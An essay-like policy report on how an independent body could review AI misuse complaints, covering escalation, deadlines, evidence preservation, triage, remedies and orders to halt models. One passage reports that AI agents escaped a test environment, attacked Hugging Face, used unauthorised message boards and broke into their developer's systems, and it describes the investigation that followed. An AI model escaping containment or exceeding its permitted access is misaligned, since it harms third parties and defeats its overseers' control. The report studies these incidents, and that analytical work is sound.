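Publishing a report of AI misuse may spread the method. If a reviewer announced which request made Grok undress people in photographs, anyone with access could try it until xAI changed the system, and the people pictured could not install anything to protect themselves. Longpre and Appel warn that a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar ones, so an announcement meant to pressure one developer could also help people misuse its competitors' models. Publishing a report like Doe's would also expose the victim.

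Project Zero uses a compromise that might also work for misuse reports. Since July 2025 it has announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it, but gives only the vendor, product, date and deadline (Willis, 2025). It also lists the flaws that vendors didn't fix in time. On 3 November 2026, its *Reporting transparency* page listed six, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

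A review body could publish a similar list of overdue misuse reports, with the developer's name and the type of harm. A stalker might use a report's date alone to work out who had reported him, so monthly totals would be safer for cases like Doe's.

Another option is for the reviewer to tell only people who can act on the report. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a US government coordinator that would receive evidence of dangerous AI capabilities and pass it to agencies able to prepare defences. A reviewer handling a misuse report would similarly take it to someone with authority over the developer and keep the details confidential.

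### Whom an evaluator inside the company could tell

The same paper on embedded assessments compares four ways for evaluators to escalate a serious finding. It covers risks from AI agents that developers use internally, not misuse by customers, but an evaluator who came across an account like Van Rootselaar's would also have to decide whom to tell.

The first option is to have no formal procedure. Evaluators report to the developer and leave the response to its usual processes, which makes it easier for a company to agree to take part. This can work well. After the testing organisation METR found a bug that left some of Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. However, nothing ensures that a serious finding will reach senior managers, and evaluators have no formal way to object to a poor response.

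Under the second option, a senior employee responsible for safety has to review the findings and oversee the response. This is cheap and fits into existing company structures, but that employee may have reasons to play down an awkward finding, or may lack the authority to order an expensive fix.

An independent oversight body, such as the board of directors, could take over if management did not act. Charnock and colleagues point out that this body would need real independence and the power to compel action. Someone would also have to define when a concern was serious enough to go to the board, or when it counted as unresolved. Evaluators who visited only occasionally might not discover until their next visit that the company had done nothing.

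The last option is to tell a government body, which may be able to investigate and order changes. This lets evaluators report a problem outside the company when its own governance fails. It also creates legal, regulatory and reputational risks for the developer, which may refuse to give evaluators access if they can report it to the government.

Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the senior employee and then the board. They would add a government body later for particularly serious or unresolved concerns. They do not examine which criteria should trigger escalation.

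In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff had already debated whether to call the police, and another employee's opinion might not have changed the result. An evaluator who disagreed would probably have needed to go to the board or the government. If a law required developers to admit evaluators, companies could no longer refuse them access because they might go to the government.

### Whether the reviewer should wait

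The argument against waiting is that the victim lives with the harm while the company decides. Nisha's image was online for about two days, so a 48-hour deadline would have expired at about the time it came down. Waiting is also pointless if the company is unlikely to respond, and OpenAI left nearly all of CCDH's test reports unanswered. Government cyber agencies take a similar view of keeping software flaws secret while vendors work on them. Their 2026 guidance, quoted in TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*, is that "long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk".

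The argument for having the outside body wait is that the developer already has the logs and staff who understand them, while an outside reviewer would first have to request the file.

Waiting also spares the reviewer the complaints that the company settles and some weak ones that people drop. There could be many weak complaints. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company received 15 times as many duplicate flaw reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long, because people now use AI agents to find flaws and write them up. A body that accepted misuse complaints before the company had handled them would probably receive the same kind of material. But if people must go to the company first, the complaints that reach the body will come from persistent people, who are not necessarily the ones in most danger.

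Very short deadlines also cause problems. Vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could make them fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others. They added that some vendors might stop trying if they could not meet the deadline. A developer might similarly deal first with reports from people likely to go to the reviewer, and leave a more serious report in the queue. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that software maintainers will "burn out and give up". That worry applies more to volunteers than to OpenAI or Google, which can hire more people to read reports.

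None of this justifies copying the 45 days that CERT/CC allows. A software vendor needs time to write, test and distribute a patch, but an AI developer can suspend a dangerous user on the day it reads the report.

A simple calculation, made for this report with invented numbers, helps show when waiting makes sense. Let *q* be the chance that the developer fixes the problem within a waiting period of *d* days, *r* the harm done on each further day, and *C* the burden of a needless review, measured in the same units as the harm.

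If the reviewer starts at once, it wastes *C* whenever the developer would have acted anyway, which gives an expected cost of *qC*. If it waits, it avoids that waste, but when the developer does nothing the victim suffers for *d* more days. The expected cost of that is (1 − *q*)*rd*. The cost of a review that turns out to be necessary is the same either way, so it drops out. Waiting is therefore better when:

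*qC* > (1 − *q*)*rd*

Suppose the waiting period is ten days and a needless review costs *C*. For a developer that fixes 80% of problems in that time, waiting is better as long as the daily harm is below 0.4*C*. For a developer that fixes only 30%, the limit is about 0.043*C*. If *C* is equivalent to $2,000, these limits are $800 and about $86 a day.

A good record is therefore a reason to give a developer some time to act, but grave harm can outweigh it. If one day of harm is as bad as a needless review, a ten-day wait is worthwhile only when the developer is more than 91% likely to act. A shorter wait is easier to justify. If the worse developer had a 30% chance of acting within a single day, the limit on daily harm would rise from 0.04*C* to 0.43*C*, about the same as for the better developer over ten days.

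The calculation assumes that the review stops the harm immediately, which favours starting early. It also assumes that an early review does not speed up a developer that would have acted anyway, which favours waiting. If a call from the reviewer made the better developer act five days sooner, the limit for a ten-day wait would fall from 0.4*C* to about 0.13*C*.

*q* is the hardest number to find. OpenAI's removal of most of the GPTs that Shen and colleagues reported is little evidence of how it handles a warning about a stalker. A reviewer would need a separate figure for each kind of report. Otherwise, a developer could get long deadlines on threats to life by removing spam quickly. The reviewer could also refuse extra time to any developer that had not published those figures.

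## What a reviewer must be able to see, order and handle

A reviewer who steps in on time still has to work out what the company did. To judge how OpenAI handled Jane Doe's warning, the reviewer would need at least:

- her report, with its attachments and the date it arrived;
- the triage record, which shows who or what read the report, when, and where they sent it;
- the logs of the man's account, including his chats, earlier flags, the August ban and his appeal;
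- the reasons for the decision, with the rules that applied at the time and any disagreement among staff.

Doe could supply only the report. The reviewer should probably ask for the triage record next, because it contains little private information and may settle the matter. If it shows that nobody opened her email, the reviewer can order OpenAI to read the email and doesn't need to see any chats to do so.

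Account logs are often the best evidence and the easiest to lose. Users may delete their chats, and a company may erase old records on a schedule, partly to protect its customers' privacy. After banning someone, it may see no reason to keep the conversations. In the Tumbler Ridge case, eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. A reviewer who arrived after a gap that long might find only a note that the account had broken the rules.

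*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only one partial rule on what a company must keep when it halts a system. Chinese measures from 2026 require a provider of human-like chatbots to store the relevant records if it limits or stops its service because of a major security threat. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve a model's weights and operating data when the government orders a stop. Neither measure is designed to preserve evidence of one person's misuse, such as a stalker's chats.

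In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief, Zaheed Kara makes a broader case for preserving evidence. Kara's main example is from July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with one another.

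Kara recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, and someone would check that they had fixed it. The brief also calls for reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use, and for better ways to trace an agent to its operator. It proposes a trial of "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage companies to report early and candidly.

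Most of this also applies to customers who misuse a chatbot, although the brief is about AI agents that misbehave. Follow-up would have been useful with Grok, which kept making sexualised images for Reuters' reporters after X had announced curbs. A safe harbour is harder to apply, because if it protected OpenAI from the consequences of admitting that it had mishandled Doe's email, it might also weaken her claim for compensation.

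### What a developer's consent allows

OpenAI allowed outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and the terms show how much access a reviewer can get without legal powers. Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they received and what OpenAI withheld.

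OpenAI gave the reviewers about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model to analyse the data. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved incomplete. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and published on 26 August, far faster than Ofcom's investigation of X.

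OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards during training and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. According to METR (2026), everything else was out of scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the main model involved.

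OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators had secured the right to describe the general terms of the arrangement, and could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation. They reported that it had not. Being able to disclose this is a useful safeguard, and anyone negotiating voluntary access should ask for it.

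The Decoder reports that METR had asked for more. It wanted outside investigators to be able to run all the models involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff, and it expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's own account omitted the specific prompt its researchers had given the agents. The outside investigators described those instructions in general terms.

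On similar terms, OpenAI might let a reviewer examine its answer to Doe's November email but not its August decision to restore the man's account. The reviewer could then write an accurate report that missed the most important mistake.

A legal mandate does not always give a reviewer the power to demand access. The EU's scientific panel can alert the European Commission to a dangerous model, but Perez notes that the panel cannot compel a developer to give it access or act on its findings. The Commission has to demand access, and panel members carry out evaluations for the Commission only if it appoints them. A review body for misuse reports would need its own right to demand records, with a penalty for refusal.

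Employees can fill gaps in the records, if the law protects them. California and Connecticut now forbid the largest developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. These laws would probably not protect an OpenAI employee who reported concerns about one stalker.

### The proposal for an independent triage body

People who care about privacy worry about a reviewer's power to demand logs, because users tell chatbots things they would not post in public. The debate became urgent in Canada after Tumbler Ridge. Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, who teaches health ethics at Simon Fraser University, proposed an independent body to assess the conversations that AI companies flag.

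Simon Fraser University (2026) lists three recommendations: Parliament should set legal thresholds for when a company must refer a flagged conversation to the authorities, a digital safety commission should triage the referrals, and new privacy legislation should support the arrangement. An article in The Tyee (2026) adds that mental health professionals, police and privacy experts should help develop the thresholds. The Digital Safety Commission in Bill C-34 has almost the same name as the recommended commission, but it would not assess individual users.

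Bélisle-Pipon (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* that the people doing the triage should be able to distinguish violent thoughts from real intent and should be accountable under public law, which OpenAI's staff are not. OpenAI has promised to report more users directly to the police, but the company would still be making the same unaccountable judgement, only more aggressively. Bélisle-Pipon also fears that people in distress will stop confiding in chatbots if they expect a police referral, though nobody has studied this effect.

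That fear applies to the triage body as well, because a frightened teenager may not care whether the stranger reading the chat works for OpenAI or the government.

*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a precedent in banking. Canadian banks report suspicious transactions to a specialised government agency. The article warns that if AI companies had to report straight to the police, officers would need to gather the context that separates real threats from false alarms. A triage body would take on some of that work.

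Review by assessors would not remove all the false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies refer 10,000 users a year and five of them are planning an attack. If the assessors recognise four of the five and correctly clear 95% of everyone else, they will refer to the police four people who are planning an attack and about 500 who are not. The police would have roughly 9,500 fewer people to look into than if they received every referral, but the assessors would have read the private conversations of all 10,000. Emily Laidlaw, who advises the Canadian government on online safety, told The Logic that badly set thresholds could expose intimate conversations on the slightest suspicion or fail to stop another attack.

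### The case against mandatory reporting

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist argues for starting with transparency instead. He would require companies to publish their safety policies, including the standards for escalating a case beyond a ban, and yearly totals of their disclosures to the police. If the published standards turned out to be too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. Geist objects to a duty to report because the same logic would extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, and because a low threshold could send the police to the homes of people who had done nothing wrong.

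Geist also thinks the public should judge OpenAI on its process and on whether it followed that process. This is fair to the employees who had to decide in June 2025, but somebody outside the company would have to see the file to check whether they followed the process. Published totals would not be enough, because they leave out the users OpenAI decided not to report. The process could also have the wrong threshold, even if staff followed it.

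BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia who is concerned about surveillance. AI companies already hold huge amounts of sensitive information and are largely free to use it as they choose. Zajko argues that making them share it with the police would worsen the problem, and that the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of it, particularly when it comes from people with mental health problems. He adds that policies written in response to a horrific crime may fail to prevent the next one and create new risks.

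A triage body staffed by clinicians would partly address the concern about expertise, but not the larger worry that companies would pass private conversations to the state.

### Reviewing past decisions without names

A reviewer with a narrower role could read a sample of closed cases, with names removed, and assess whether the company had set its threshold sensibly. It would not refer anyone to the police. It could report, for example, that staff had ignored a stated plan in 12 of 200 cases or had banned dozens of novelists.

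This would meet most of Geist's objections. It would create no new duty to report users, and it would give the public information that no company's policy page can. It would also have been a reasonable way to test the threshold OpenAI was using in 2025, if the sample included cases that staff had decided not to report.

Zajko's concern would remain to some extent. Removing the name from a long conversation does not make it anonymous, since people mention their employer, their illness or their school. In a town as small as Tumbler Ridge, a few such details would identify almost anyone. The company would also have to keep banned users' chats long enough for someone to review them, which weakens those users' privacy even if nobody reads them. Reviewers could reduce the risk by reading the files on the company's premises and taking away only their notes.

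The reviewer would also need a plan for what to do if it finds a case that still looks dangerous. The company could keep the key that links each file to a person, and the reviewer could order the company to reopen the case within hours. The reviewer would then be doing some triage, but for a handful of people rather than thousands.

Review with names removed does not suit a complaint like Doe's, because she has already named the man and the reviewer has to be sure that OpenAI looked at the right account.

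### Remedies from mildest to most severe

The reviewer should normally begin by asking the company to explain its decision in writing. Someone at the company must look at the report before they can explain the decision, so the request alone may fix many cases of neglect. The reviewer can also check the explanation against the logs.

Publication puts some pressure on a company that will not explain itself, but the published account has to leave out most of what happened to the victim. Publication also has little effect on a company that does not mind criticism.

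An order to reconsider is stronger. The reviewer would name what the company had overlooked, such as the voicemails Doe received after her first email, and set a deadline for a new decision. The company would still make that decision, which is sensible when it knows its systems better than the reviewer does. Meta's Oversight Board can make decisions on individual posts that bind Meta. If a life is in danger, a reviewer of AI misuse may also need the power to issue binding orders, at least to suspend an account for a few days.

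The reviewer should choose carefully what to fine developers for. A developer can easily see how to avoid a fine for ignoring reports, destroying logs or disobeying an order. But fining it for every dangerous user it fails to spot would lead it to report large numbers of harmless people, unless it also had to pay for those mistakes.

The most severe remedy is an order to restrict or withdraw a model, which makes sense only when the problem lies in the model and affects many people. One stalker's misuse of ChatGPT does not justify withdrawing it from hundreds of millions of users. Grok's image editing in January 2026 came much closer to justifying such an order, but even then the order could have been limited to that function.

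### Who can order a halt

Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. In roughly 80% of these, nothing stopped the system. Where someone could in principle have stopped a system that caused informational, economic or social harm, such as deepfakes or fraud, there was usually a practical way to do it, but nobody had clear legal authority to use it. For robots, vehicles and other physical systems, there was usually no technical way to stop them.

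The cases come from news reports, and judging whether the misuse could have been stopped takes some guesswork. Still, deepfakes and fraud are typical forms of misuse, so the finding suggests that a reviewer with legal authority could make a real difference.

Only seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey contain a binding requirement about stopping AI systems. Under the EU's AI Act, a company using a high-risk system must suspend it if it may be dangerous. The system must also have a stop button or something similar, but no public authority can use it. The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model is the only binding provision in the survey that applies directly to such models.

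Vietnam's authorities can require a company to suspend a system after a serious incident. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can call for an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, but Perez doubts that a power held by so many agencies would work in an emergency.

The United States has no AI-specific law that lets the government halt a running system. On 12 June 2026, the government instead used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter against the bypass that prompted the order. The government got a fix in under three weeks, but every customer lost access, and nearly all of them had done nothing wrong.

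A narrower order would often be better. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be able to suspend a particular account or pattern of use as well as a whole model. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take proportionate action after certain incidents. Perez argues that an authority issuing an emergency order should give its reasons, limit the disruption to other users, and let the order expire after a short period unless it shows that the order is still necessary. The authority should also specify what has to happen before the service can resume. A reviewer could apply the same rules to the suspension of one account.

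### The wrongly accused user

Anyone whose account the company suspends should be able to answer the accusation, because some complaints will be mistaken and some will come from abusers. A stalker might report his former girlfriend for threats she never made, so that she loses her account or has to explain herself to the police.

When nothing is urgent, it is fairest to hear the user before acting. In an emergency, the reviewer could suspend first and hear the user afterwards, as long as it does so quickly. The AI Kill Switch Act has a timetable worth borrowing, under which a developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, while the order stayed in force.

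Giving the accused user a hearing may put the complainant at risk. If OpenAI had told Doe's stalker why it was suspending him, he could have guessed who had complained. The company can ask a user about his own chats without mentioning a report, if those chats provide enough grounds. When the case depends on what the victim sent, the reviewer may have to give him only the gist and check the evidence more carefully on his behalf. The reviewer should warn the victim before telling him anything.

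A police visit is harder to undo than a suspension, and the user usually cannot argue against it in advance. These are good reasons to require stronger evidence for calling the police than for a short suspension.

### Choosing among too many complaints

No reviewer could do all this for every complaint. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated an authority that can handle only half of the work it receives, and they expect real authorities to face similar pressure. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards recorded about 20 a month in 2018 and as many as 844 a month in early 2024.

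In the simulation, an average month brings 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and five from experts. Each report has a cost, meaning the work it takes to investigate, and a potential damage *d*. It also has an accessibility score *a* between 0 and 1, which measures how easily people could run into the problem or exploit it. Together these give its priority:

*p* = log(1 + *a* × *d*)

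The logarithm keeps a few extreme reports from dominating the ranking.

Cebrian and his co-authors compared four ways for the authority to choose reports: in order of arrival, at random, by highest priority, or by balancing priority against variety so that it did not spend all its time on one kind of risk. They ran each policy 100 times over 15 simulated months, and used the first three months to set the authority's capacity. The last column below divides the average damage by the average cost.

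| Policy | Average potential damage of handled reports | Average cost | Damage per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.60 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.17 | 25 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.18 | 50 |
| Priority balanced with variety | 458 | 9.67 | 47 |

For the same amount of work, handling the highest-priority reports first addressed about 2.4 times as much potential damage as handling reports in order of arrival. The authority handled fewer reports this way because the serious ones took longer. Adding variety reduced the benefit by only about 5%, but a few enormous risks drive these averages, so a difference that small may not be meaningful.

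Both policies that used priority gave more weight to experts and organised testers, and less to ordinary users. Cebrian and his co-authors then modelled how this might affect future reporting. In their model, each group's incentive to report rises when the authority handles more of its reports than the group expects, and falls when it handles fewer. Over time, experts reported more and the other groups less. Security problems became rarer, while problems with content moderation and users' experience came back because the authority neglected them.

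These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The model assigns expert reports much higher potential damage, so a policy that prioritises damage is bound to favour experts. The feedback effect is also an assumption about how people behave. As a check, Cebrian and colleagues applied the ranking to 152,296 toxic conversations from a public collection of ChatGPT chats. Ranking by priority again dealt with the most harmful material first, but this check could not show whether people stop reporting when an authority ignores them.

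They plausibly do, though a stalking victim may send only one report. The effect would probably reach her through a charity or a friend who tells her not to bother reporting.

A body flooded with misuse complaints should therefore read possible threats to life first, whoever sends them and whenever they arrive. It should be wary of ranking reports by how many people the problem could affect, because that would put Doe's complaint below a report of a jailbreak that thousands of people could use for petty fraud. Everyone else should at least get a short reply explaining that the body will not investigate and where they can go instead.

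Staff should also spend some time checking a random sample of the lowest-ranked complaints. If they open 50 and find three death threats, they will know something is wrong with the ranking.
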